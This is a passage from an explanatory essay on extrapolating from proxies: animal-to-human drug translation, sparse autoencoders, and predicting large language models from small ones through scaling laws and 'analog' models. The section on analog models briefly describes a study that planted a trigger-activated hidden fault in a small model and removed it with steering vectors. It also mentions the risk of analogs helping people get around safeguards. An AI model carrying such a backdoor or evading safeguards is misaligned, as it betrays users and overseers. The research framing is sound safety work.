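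These failures might mean that language models lack the features the toy model assumes, or only that sparse autoencoders are bad at finding them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the second possibility by running sparse autoencoders on artificial data in which they had planted the features. The autoencoders recovered only about a tenth of the features, even though they reconstructed most of the data. Since the features were certainly there, the method was at fault in that test. Nobody can run the same check on a language model, because there is no list of its true features.

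## How often findings in mice hold in humans

Drug researchers can often check a proxy against its target, because many treatments they test in animals later go into human trials, and reviewers can compare the results. Reviews differ on how often animal findings hold in humans, with figures from under 4 percent to 86 percent, largely because they count different things. Most of the reviews cover rats and other animals as well as mice.

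### How many treatments reach patients

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, found 122 systematic reviews that assessed whether treatments carried over from animals to people. The reviews covered 54 diseases and 367 treatments. For each treatment, the researchers looked up the first animal study, the first human study, the first randomised trial (one that assigns patients to a treatment by chance) and any approval. A treatment counted as approved if the FDA had approved it or British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it.

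Treatments take time to develop, so the main figures cover only the 281 whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half of these had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent had reached a randomised trial and 5 percent had been approved.

The 5 percent approval rate depends heavily on which diseases the reviews covered. Almost three-fifths of the 281 treatments were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only 1 percent of those won approval. For cancer the rate was 20 percent, but that was only three of 15 treatments. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that people may be more likely to review translation in fields where something has already succeeded, which would make the overall rate too high. For 49 of the treatments, the first animal study came out after the first clinical trial, so the animal results can't have been the reason for starting the trial.

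Ineichen and colleagues' figure is the approval rate for all treatments tested in animals, whatever the result. *The 5% Problem*, an article on how other researchers have used the figure, describes it as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals, but that rate could be somewhat higher.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested new treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in small animals, mostly rats. For 20 percent of the studies, it found evidence that the treatment had gone on to human trials. That group included 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify. Regulators had approved three of them (3.6 percent) as new drugs for the injury tested in the animal studies. Another 29 had approval for some other condition, and 15 had clearly failed in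 trials.

The 20 percent is a share of studies, while the 3.6 percent is a share of drugs that had already reached human trials, so a drug from the original rodent studies probably had a less than 3.6 percent chance of such an approval. The 3.6 percent figure is also imprecise because it is based on only three successes, and the review gives a range of 1.2 to 10.1 percent.

Entwistle and colleagues add that six of the seven drugs that meet their looser definition of success later had major safety problems. This is weaker evidence against animal models, because the rodent studies in the review tested whether the drugs helped, and the review counts expensive lawsuits as major safety problems. The review also has no comparison group, although it cites an analysis in which about a third of all new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action.

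### Low approval and high agreement

Ineichen and colleagues also report an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems inconsistent with an approval rate of 5 percent. The figure comes from 62 treatments that each had at least five published animal studies. Overall, 79 percent of the animal studies and 62 percent of the clinical studies were positive. They calculated the ratio between these two shares for each treatment, then pooled the ratios to get 0.86.

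The 86 percent figure is a pooled ratio, so animals and people need not have agreed about 86 percent of the treatments. Suppose one drug has positive results in nine of ten animal studies but only three of ten human ones, and another has positive results in three of ten animal studies and nine of ten human ones. The human-to-animal ratios are 1/3 and 3, which give 1 when pooled in the usual way. By this measure that is perfect concordance, even though the animal results were misleading for both drugs.

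Approval also requires much more than a positive study. Ineichen and colleagues accepted each clinical study's conclusions as reported and counted any outcome, including secondary ones. Many early human studies are small and have no control group. Among randomised trials alone, the positive share fell to 50 percent, but only about one in eight treatments that reached a randomised trial was later approved.

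Regulators may be rejecting useful treatments, or animal studies and early human studies may agree because they share weaknesses that make both overstate the benefit. Ineichen and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They cite a review of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials, and again in large ones. This fits their explanation because stricter approval rules would not make a measured benefit smaller.

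Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as agreement. Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* that most estimates have used the *two-trials rule*, which requires a statistically significant effect in the same direction in both species. In the studies they used as the basis for their simulations, amino acid supplements during pregnancy lowered blood pressure by about 24 points on average in animals and 4 in women. Results like these can pass the rule even though the average reduction was more than five times as large in animals as in women. The rule can also count a real effect as a failure if the animal study was too small to detect it.

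Earlier estimates vary just as much. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes one study in which about a third of highly cited animal experiments led to randomised trials. In another study, three of six treatments had similar effects in animals and people. In a third study, 16 promising treatments reached clinical trials, and 12 of them had positive results.

### What a two-by-two table shows

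Researchers also use animals to find out whether a drug is harmful. Olson and colleagues studied 150 drugs and found that animals had shown 71 percent of the toxic effects that people experienced. *Six decades of evidence*, an article on why drugs fail in clinical trials, reports that rodents alone showed 43 percent of these effects and other animals alone showed 63 percent.

A drug that harms animals does not necessarily have a 71 percent chance of harming people, as the invented figures below show. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drugs damage the human liver.

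| | Damages human livers | Does not damage human livers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages animal livers | 71 | 639 | 710 |
| Does not damage animal livers | 29 | 261 | 290 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The animals showed liver damage for 71 of the 100 harmful drugs, the same rate as in the study by Olson and colleagues. But they also showed it for 639 of the 900 harmless ones, again 71 percent. Of the 710 drugs that damaged animal livers, only 71, or 10 percent, were harmful to people. A drug picked at random has the same 10 percent chance of being harmful, so this test does not help identify harmful drugs.

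Now suppose that only 90 of the harmless drugs had damaged animal livers. The animals would still have shown 71 percent of the human toxicities, but 71 of the 161 drugs that failed the test, or 44 percent, would now be harmful to people. The 71 percent is calculated from the first column only. Without the second column, nobody can tell how well the test predicts harm to people.

Clean results can also mislead. In the table, 261 of the 290 drugs that did not harm the animals were safe for people. That is 90 percent, the same as the share of all the drugs that were safe for people.

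*Likelihood ratios* avoid this problem because they don't depend on how common the harm is. For a bad result, the ratio is the share of harmful drugs the test flags divided by the share of harmless drugs it flags. It is 1 for the worthless test and about 7 for the better one. For a clean result, the ratio is the share of harmless drugs that pass divided by the share of harmful drugs that pass. Again, 1 means the result carries no information.

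*Six decades of evidence* quotes an analysis by the IQ Consortium, an industry group, which found that when animals were free of a toxic effect, people were too in 86 percent of cases. The consortium's other figures imply that people were free of the effect in about 80 percent of all cases, so a clean animal test raised that probability only slightly, to 86 percent. A toxic effect in animals was more informative and raised the probability of harm in people from about 20 to 43 percent.

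In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026) of the drug company Johnson & Johnson compared a much larger set of reports, covering 7,565 drugs, and found the same asymmetry. Most of their ratios for clean results were close to 1, so when monkeys tolerate a drug, as they did TGN1412, we usually learn little about whether people will.

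Some bad results predicted harm in humans much better than others. The ratio was only 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity", a general term for liver damage, but above 300 for hepatitis caused by the immune system. Findings therefore seem to carry over much better when the harm is described precisely. The exact ratios are less reliable, because Liu and Fan had to count unreported effects as absent, and researchers may not have looked for them.

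All these studies also omit the drugs that companies abandoned because of results in animals. Some of those drugs would have harmed people, and others might have been safe and useful. Their effects in humans remain unknown, as *Six decades of evidence* points out, so nobody can complete the top row of the real table.

### Opposite conclusions about inflammation

The choice of which cases to count also led to a well-known dispute about inflammation. In 2013, Seok and colleagues claimed in the title of a paper that genomic responses in mice "poorly mimic" those in human inflammatory diseases. Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and published a paper with almost the same title, but with "greatly" instead of "poorly".

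Seok and colleagues compared how strongly genes in humans and mice became more or less active after burns, other injuries and exposure to endotoxin, a bacterial poison. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a 2013 commentary, reports that they found almost no correlation between about 5,000 human genes and their mouse counterparts. This seemed to explain why treatments developed in animals had failed to control inflammation in severely injured patients in more than 150 clinical trials, a figure given in *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models*.

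*Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* traces the disagreement to the choice of genes. Seok and colleagues chose genes whose activity changed in patients, whether or not it changed in mice. Takao and Miyakawa chose genes whose activity changed significantly in both species.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 genes respond in patients. In mice, 200 of these also respond, 180 of them in the same direction as in patients. The other 800 only fluctuate randomly in mice, so about 400 of them will match the direction in patients by chance. The two species therefore agree on direction for about 580 of the 1,000 genes, or 58 percent, which is little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Among the 200 genes that respond in both species, they agree for 90 percent.

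Whether to include the 800 genes that don't respond in mice depends on the question. They need to be included to measure how much of the human response mice reproduce, and left out to test whether the genes that respond in both species respond alike. Takao and Miyakawa's selection, which leaves them out, makes agreement easier to find and can't support the claim that mice reproduce the human response as a whole.

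Researchers who have only mouse results need to know how likely a gene that responds in mice is to respond the same way in patients. Neither selection measures this, because both leave out genes that respond only in mice. If the example included 200 such genes, a total of 400 genes would respond in mice, and 180 of them, or 45 percent, would respond the same way in patients. Leaving out the mouse-only genes is the same mistake as judging a toxicity test from one column of the table.

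*Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* mentions another weakness of the comparison, which set a varied group of patients against a single uniform strain of mouse. How well mice appear to match humans may also depend on when researchers take the samples. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model*, a 2022 study of mouse cells exposed to endotoxin, found that the genes that became more active after one hour were concentrated in several well-known inflammation pathways, while other groups of responding genes were not.

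*Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (2016) blames the lack of standard methods, which lets researchers filter genes as they see fit. It proposes comparing whole sets of genes that work together. This resembles Sartori's functional identity key, which matches groups of parts by the job they do, and it has the same limitation. A match between sets does not show that any particular gene behaves the same way in both species.

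The 2013 commentary went far beyond the data in concluding that there was no reason to expect a better correlation in any other field. The data covered only inflammation, and even there the result depended on which genes were selected. A low correlation across thousands of genes also doesn't show whether a drug that acts on one of them would work in both species.

### Mice that seemed to respond to drugs

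In the ALS research, by contrast, the problem began in the mouse experiments, before anyone drew a conclusion about people. *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, from the ALS Therapy Development Institute in Massachusetts, explains how a drug that does nothing can appear to lengthen the mice's lives.

The mice carry about 23 copies of the mutated human SOD1 gene and live for 134 days on average. Some inherit fewer copies and live about 195 days on average. Others die early of infections or injuries unrelated to ALS. Littermates tend to have similar lifespans, and females outlive males by about four days. If a few long-lived littermates end up in the treated group, or a few mice in the untreated group die accidentally, a drug can appear to extend survival even if it has no effect.

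To measure this problem, the institute's researchers simulated studies using the records of more than 2,000 untreated mice. A computer picked mice at random, labelled some "treated" and others "control", and compared their survival. No mouse had received a drug, so every difference was spurious. With four mice per group and no precautions, the groups differed by more than 5 percent, or about a week of life, in 58 percent of the simulated studies. Excluding mice that had too few gene copies or had died of other causes reduced this to 36 percent. Splitting littermates between the groups brought it down to 30 percent. With all these precautions and at least 24 mice per group, it fell almost to zero, but most of the published studies had used between five and ten mice per group.

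Of 81 published effects, 69 were small enough that noise could have produced them, though the simulation can't show that it did. The retests are stronger evidence because they used many more mice. The table gives the change in average survival for six of the eight compounds.

| Drug | Published change in survival | Change in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | +49% | +1.9% |
| Celecoxib | +19% to +25% | +0.5% |
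| Creatine | +18% to +20% | +0.7% |
| Minocycline | +16% | −0.6% |
| Ceftriaxone | +11% | +1.0% |
| Riluzole | +9% to +10% | +2.0% |

None of the changes in the retests was statistically significant. The minocycline comparison is less exact than some of the others, because the published result in the table came from a dose of 50 mg/kg, while the retest gave roughly 400 mg/kg a day in food.

The usual lifespan of 134 days also casts doubt on the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Their treated mice lived for 136.8 days on average, about as long as the institute's mice usually did, while their untreated mice lived for only 125.6. Early deaths among the untreated mice may therefore explain the gap. The institute's researchers noticed the same pattern in several other studies. But laboratories differ in how they decide that a mouse has reached the end of its life, so comparing lifespans between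 laboratories can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

Lithium had a similar history. An early study reported that it extended these mice's lives by a month, and a small trial in patients also looked promising. In 2009, *No Benefit from Chronic Lithium Dosing* reported a retest that split siblings between the groups and kept the investigators from knowing which mice had received the drug. The retest found no benefit, and neither did three larger trials in patients.

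Minocycline, creatine, celecoxib and lithium failed both in these retests and in patients, but this does not show that the mice can predict which drugs will work in humans, because a mouse model in which no drug works would match every human failure. The institute had tested more than 70 drugs without finding one that significantly changed survival, and its researchers suggested that the disease in these mice might be too aggressive for any drug that did not act directly on SOD1. Riluzole can't show whether the mice would respond to an effective drug, because its benefit in patients is so small that even groups of 50 mice would probably miss an equivalent effect.

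Tofersen, which reduces the amount of SOD1 protein that cells make, is a better test. *Crossing Barriers* reports that it delayed the disease and lengthened survival in mice and rats with the human SOD1 gene. *Rethinking antisense oligonucleotide therapeutics for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes the main human trial, in 108 patients with SOD1 mutations. The drug lowered the protein in their spinal fluid by 38 percent relative to placebo, but after 28 weeks it had made no significant difference to the trial's main measure, everyday function in patients whose disease was advancing quickly. Longer follow-up suggested some benefit from starting early.

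The FDA approved tofersen in 2023, according to *Targeting Protein Aggregation in ALS*. The finding about the protein thus carried over to the patients who most resemble the mice, but the evidence that the drug helps them is less clear. A count of approvals would still include tofersen as a success.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a treatment works in animals but fails in people, the animal experiment may have been flawed, the animals may have differed from the patients in a way that mattered, or the human trial may have missed a real benefit. Approval rates don't show which of these happened, but other evidence sometimes does.

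The most direct check is to repeat the animal experiment under stricter conditions. If the effect disappears, as it did in the SOD1 mice, there is no need to look for a difference between species. Researchers have often skipped basic precautions. Entwistle and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the studies in their review described an adequate method of randomly assigning animals to groups, and only 34 percent clearly kept the people assessing the results from knowing which animals had been treated. Reporting has improved a little since then. In Danish studies cited by Entwistle and colleagues, the share that mentioned randomisation rose from 24 percent in 2009 to 41 percent in 2018.

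If the effect survives, the next question is how the animals differed from the patients. Some of these differences are biological. Natalizumab helped both animals and people with multiple sclerosis, but Ineichen and colleagues note that the animal studies missed a severe side effect because it is caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. Mice with a mutation in another gene linked to ALS, TDP43, seemed a promising proxy until researchers discovered the mice were dying of blocked bowels.

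Other differences come from how researchers set up the experiment. They have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are elderly and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Researchers could correct this difference in timing by giving animals the drugs later, without changing the species.

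The human trial can also be at fault. Early trials are often too small to detect a moderate benefit, and some measure outcomes that matter little to patients. A small trial can also suggest a benefit that does not exist, as the lithium trial did.

Progesterone looked promising in many rodent studies of brain injury, but two trials with 882 and 1,195 patients found no benefit. Trials of that size are unlikely to have missed a large effect, so the problem probably arose before the trials. Without a strict repeat of the rodent experiments, however, nobody can say whether progesterone worked in rodents but failed to carry over to humans, or never worked in rodents either.

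Entwistle and colleagues count publication bias, the tendency to publish only positive results, as part of the failure of animal models. That seems wrong, since the bias comes from researchers and journals and would distort the record of any other proxy in the same way. A low success rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the rate for medical devices, whose developers make little use of animals, and think that rate might be similarly modest.

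### Replacing the animals

If the difference between species is the main problem, using human material should help. *The 5% Problem* reports that a growing number of researchers cite the low approval rate as a reason to develop such methods, while others argue that animals are indispensable for some purposes. One option is the *humanised mouse*, which carries human genes, cells or tissue. Liu and Fan mention humanised mice that develop cytokine release syndrome, the kind of reaction TGN1412 caused. These mice show visible symptoms and raised levels of several human cytokines. *Organoids* are small clumps of tissue, usually grown from human stem cells, that reproduce part of an organ's structure. Computer models predict a drug's effects from its chemistry or from records of earlier drugs.

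The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which became law in 2022, removed the US requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials. Entwistle and colleagues read it as regulators acknowledging that animal studies had not predicted human results well enough. But Congress, not regulators, passed the act. It still allows animal tests, and its passage doesn't show that other methods predict better.

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies (the class of drug that includes TGN1412) and some other drugs. It aimed to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. In December 2025 it published draft guidance that would let developers of many antibodies shorten or skip long studies in monkeys. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because they attach to particular human molecules, and an animal's version of the molecule,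 or the cells that carry it, may be different.

The replacements are still proxies. A liver organoid is made of human cells, but it has no bloodstream and usually no immune system, so researchers drawing conclusions about patients have to assume that their absence makes no difference. Cultured cells, for instance, did not show how living rats compensate for compactin. The SOD1 mice are partly humanised, since they carry a human gene, but they were still not a good guide to ALS in general.

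Developers also have to fill in the same two-by-two table for an organoid or a computer program as for a mouse. Suppose an organoid test detects 90 of the 100 drugs that damage the human liver and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 that don't. That would be an excellent test, yet half of its warnings would be false. To check whether it performs this well, developers need drugs whose effects in people are known, and most of those drugs reached people only after passing animal tests. Developers therefore learn little from this check about the drugs that animal tests would have screened out, where dropping those tests would make the most difference.

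Liu and Fan's AI system answers questions about drug safety by relying on their records of what happened in animals. Such a system can make better use of past experiments and may help researchers avoid unnecessary new ones, but it can't replace new experiments when a drug works in a way the records don't cover.

The best proxy depends on the claim. Human immune cells are the obvious choice for testing whether an antibody activates human immune cells, but studying how several organs respond together still requires a whole body.

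## Predicting large AI systems from smaller tests

The largest language models cost too much to train repeatedly, so AI companies try out most ideas on small models first. They then need a rule for predicting a large model's behavior from these results. For one property, how well a model predicts text, researchers have worked out such a rule, called a *scaling law*.

### The scaling law as a key

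A language model assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A simple scaling law is

L(N) = E + A / N^a

Here L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters. E is the *irreducible error*, the loss that would remain however large the model, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest, A / N^a, is the excess loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as models grow.

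Suppose, as an invented example, that the excess loss is 1.6 at 10⁷ parameters, 0.8 at 10⁸ and 0.4 at 10⁹. Each tenfold increase in size halves it, so 10^a = 2 and a is about 0.3. Two more tenfold increases give an excess loss of 0.1 at 10¹¹ parameters. If E is 1.7, the total loss is 3.3 at 10⁷ parameters, 2.5 at 10⁸, 2.1 at 10⁹, 1.9 at 10¹⁰ and 1.8 at 10¹¹.

| Parameters | Excess loss | Total loss | |
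|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 1.6 | 3.3 | measured |
| 10⁸ | 0.8 | 2.5 | measured |
| 10⁹ | 0.4 | 2.1 | measured |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.2 | 1.9 | predicted |
| 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 1.8 | predicted |

A loss of 3.3 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 4 percent, and a loss of 1.8 means about 17 percent.

In DEKI's terms, the small models exemplify their losses, the formula is the key, and researchers impute a loss of 1.8 to the large model. Researchers have to estimate E, A and a from the same small models, so any error in measuring those models also distorts the key. They can measure only the total loss, not the excess. If they had measured 2.15 at 10⁹ parameters instead of 2.1, the curve through the three points would put E at about 1.88 and the loss at 10¹¹ parameters at 1.93. If they had measured 2.05, it would put E at 1.47 and the predicted loss at 1.65. An error of 0.05 in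 one measurement would therefore change the prediction by about 0.13 or 0.15.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real models. They fitted the law to several independent samples of training runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely in that range but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of E varied widely. Predictions were still good up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest models used in the fits.

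The uncertainty about E can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where they place the steps that keep a model's internal numbers on a steady scale. When they allowed each design its own E, the older design appeared to overtake the newer one at sizes larger than those they tested. When they assumed a shared E, the newer design stayed ahead. They preferred the newer design because it did better at the sizes they tested and was easier to train. AI researchers had already reached the same conclusion after nearly three years of work, so this was a weaker test than predicting an unknown result.

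The law also appears only when the small models are trained well. Researchers choose settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are rarer for small models. About 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A badly tuned small model doesn't show the best loss a model of its size can reach, which is what researchers need to know.

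The simple formula also ignores the amount of training text. A fuller version adds a term for it:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

D is the number of word pieces in the training text, and B and b play the same roles as A and a. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from experiments like these that model size should grow much faster than the amount of text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, developers who followed the earlier advice trained several large models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters researchers counted and how they tuned their small models. These details matter most at the small sizes the researchers had measured.

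### From loss to skill

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a task may depend on a few crucial words. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves about one problem in 1,000. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. Steady improvement on the steps would look like a sudden jump in the test score, and someone who had seen only the smaller models might conclude that larger ones would fail too.

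Loss is an even worse guide to behaviour, such as whether a model misleads its users or helps with a dangerous request. Companies shape much of this behaviour in further training, after a model has learned to predict text, so two models with the same loss before that training could behave very differently after it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39 percent), performance improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

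Some trends also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different texts, they have to measure each model's loss on the same separate text. On one test of answering questions in conversation, the ranking of two training collections reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. A test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down one in another, which used fewer answer choices. The 39 percent figure comes from one set of models, so it isn't a general success rate, but it shows that researchers need to check each task before relying on a trend.

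Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving out loss altogether. They worked at Apple and trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula predicts a test score directly from C, the amount of computation used in training:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for lucky guesses. A and α are fitted separately for each test. If the right-hand side starts at 4 and keeps halving, Q goes from 2 percent to 14, 37, 61, 78 and 88 percent. The formula can therefore describe a score that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

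Krajewski and colleagues used their smaller training runs to directly predict the test scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 popular tests, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. They argue that predicting the loss first and then the score is less accurate because the errors of the two steps add up.

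This success is compatible with the failures on other tasks. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mixture of training text fixed and increased its amount in proportion to the model's size. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their formula could not have predicted a skill that had yet to appear. Because computation grows with both model size and the amount of text, 6.7 times as much computation means a model only about 2.6 times as large. The model in the invented example above grew by a factor of 100, from 10⁹ to 10¹¹ parameters.

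Keeping the training text the same may be especially important. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research which found that models trained on the same text have similar skills whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. When the text differs, equal loss no longer implies similar skills. They therefore recommend small experiments for comparing designs but warn against relying on loss to compare training data.

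### Choosing training data

To choose training data, companies only need to rank the options. A ranking should be easier to get right than a predicted score, just as it is easier to predict that interest rates will fall than to predict by how much.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often rankings of training text based on small models hold for larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. They repeated the training with three random starting points, but stopped most of the repeat runs early. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

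Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 collections, compared with 50 percent for guessing. About 60 of the predictions were wrong, though some of those errors probably matter little, because the two collections may be almost equally good. Scores for the largest models could vary by as much as 2 points between runs on the same text.

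A ranking at one size can't predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow. A scaling law could in principle, because it follows the trend across several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting one, but none led to better choices than the simple ranking for the same amount of computation. Trends often appeared to cross, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise.

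Success also varied greatly between tests. Very small models were enough to choose the best data for a set of easy science questions. On three other tests, including one on completing everyday stories, small models were little help until they used more than a certain amount of computation. On a set of yes-or-no questions, no smaller model did much better than guesswork, though partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models did.

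Changing what is measured sometimes makes small models more useful for choosing training data. Small models almost never write a correct program, so their scores on programming tests can't separate good training data from bad. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the models gave to a correct program, the share of right choices of training data rose to about 80 percent. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

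Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, question how such comparisons are set up. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings, to be fair to each collection, but a company that has chosen its data will tune the large model's settings to suit that data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same collection, one with more of its repeated text removed. They make the same criticism of DataDecide, whose large models also were not tuned to each collection. DataDecide's 80 percent may therefore not apply to large models that companies have tuned.

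They suggest training the small models with a learning rate far lower than usual. A simplified calculation for a single training step shows why this might work. If η is the learning rate, the step reduces the loss by roughly

ηg − ½η²h

where g measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction, and h measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose that g is 10 and h is 100 for one collection, while g is 8 and h is 20 for another. At a learning rate of 0.1, the reductions are 0.5 and 0.7, so the second collection looks better. At 0.01 they are 0.095 and 0.079, and the first looks better. When η is tiny, the term with η² hardly matters and the ranking depends almost entirely on g.

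Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 collections, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each collection. They measured agreement between the small and large models' rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used very low ones. A low rate produces a worse small model but a better guide to the large one. Using the same settings for a proxy and its target doesn't always make them comparable. Froude's method also requires different settings, since the shipbuilder has to tow her model at a fifth of the ship's speed.

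Both studies tested models only up to 1 billion parameters. The largest language models are hundreds of times bigger, and neither study shows that the rankings would stay the same at that size.

### Small "analog" models

Many companies don't let outside researchers examine how their largest models work. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would give these researchers a proxy. A company that released a very large model would also have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data and then *distil* the large model into it, which means training the analog to imitate the large model's outputs. Compliance would be voluntary in the first year.

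Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog of a large model would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1 percent of the cost of training the large model. Outside researchers would look for safety problems and fixes in the analog, and the company that built the large model would apply what they learned to it.

This plan depends on whether the fixes carry over. Upadhyay and colleagues' best evidence concerns *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. One of the four colleagues led a study that planted a hidden fault, which appeared in response to a trigger, in a model with half a billion parameters. A steering vector almost removed the fault. The researchers then trained a small network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In those models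 the fault had appeared nearly every time, and the translated vector reduced this to less than 5 percent of the time. Another group found that vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked about as well in a model with 8 billion as that model's own vectors did.

In these experiments the target was at most eight times the size of the proxy, whereas a target would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Fitting the translation also requires access to the internal activity of both models, so outsiders could find a vector in the analog, but only the company could translate it and check that it worked.

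The proposal also rests on two more general claims. The first is that models become more alike internally as they grow. Upadhyay and colleagues support this partly with research on superposition, but that support is weak because sparse autoencoders can give inconsistent results even for a single model. The second is that models' abilities improve smoothly with size. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted 28 irregular tasks, which is evidence against relying on this claim.

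Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may arise only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They also discuss the risks that an analog could reveal trade secrets, take customers from the original, or help people find ways around its safeguards. They would limit these risks by keeping the analog small, delaying its release and testing it first, though a smaller analog is probably a worse proxy.

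Distillation adds another difficulty because it trains the analog to match the original's outputs, which the analog may produce by a different mechanism. Inferring a shared mechanism from matching outputs would be the functional fallacy that LaFollette and Shanks describe. Shared training data and a similar design make a shared mechanism more likely but don't guarantee it. An analog would still be a good source of hypotheses for companies to test on the original. It would be much weaker evidence that the original is safe, since it might lack the behaviour that makes the original dangerous.

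### What replaces shared ancestry

Biologists can appeal to evolution when they extend a finding from yeast to humans. An analog has a similar connection to the model it imitates, and so does a fine-tuned model to its base model. But two models trained separately inherit nothing from each other, even if they have the same design and learn from the same text.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what could justify applying a finding about one model's inner workings to another model. The extrapolator's circle applies here too, because researchers who could examine the second model's mechanism would not need to study the first model.

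Trott begins by listing five ways in which two models might have the "same" mechanism. Parts of the two models could perform the same function, occupy similar positions, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar patterns of parameters. A finding might carry over in one of these respects but not in another.

Trott tested two of them by studying *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier words. Some heads concentrate on the word piece just before the current one. Trott looked for these heads in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. The study covered four model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size.

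The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 2 billion word pieces of training. Their development had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. A researcher could therefore predict when such a head would form in another Pythia model, but not exactly where.

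Training probably tends to produce these heads because looking at the previous word helps to predict the next one. The models started from different random parameters, so they can't have inherited the heads from a common ancestor. Biologists call this kind of result convergent evolution when it occurs in living things. If models are alike for this reason, researchers should expect a mechanism to recur when the training task strongly rewards it, and be less confident that accidental features of one model will appear in others. Planning, deception and other complex behaviours may be harder to predict, because a model might learn them in several ways.

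Trott deliberately chose a simple mechanism and closely related models to test whether findings carry over even under favourable conditions. The study measured the heads' attention patterns but did not test how the heads contributed to the models' predictions. Trott hopes that researchers will eventually build a "phylogeny" of models, a classification that predicts which ones share which mechanisms. Until then, the fact that two systems are both language models is a weak reason to assume that a finding about one applies to the other.

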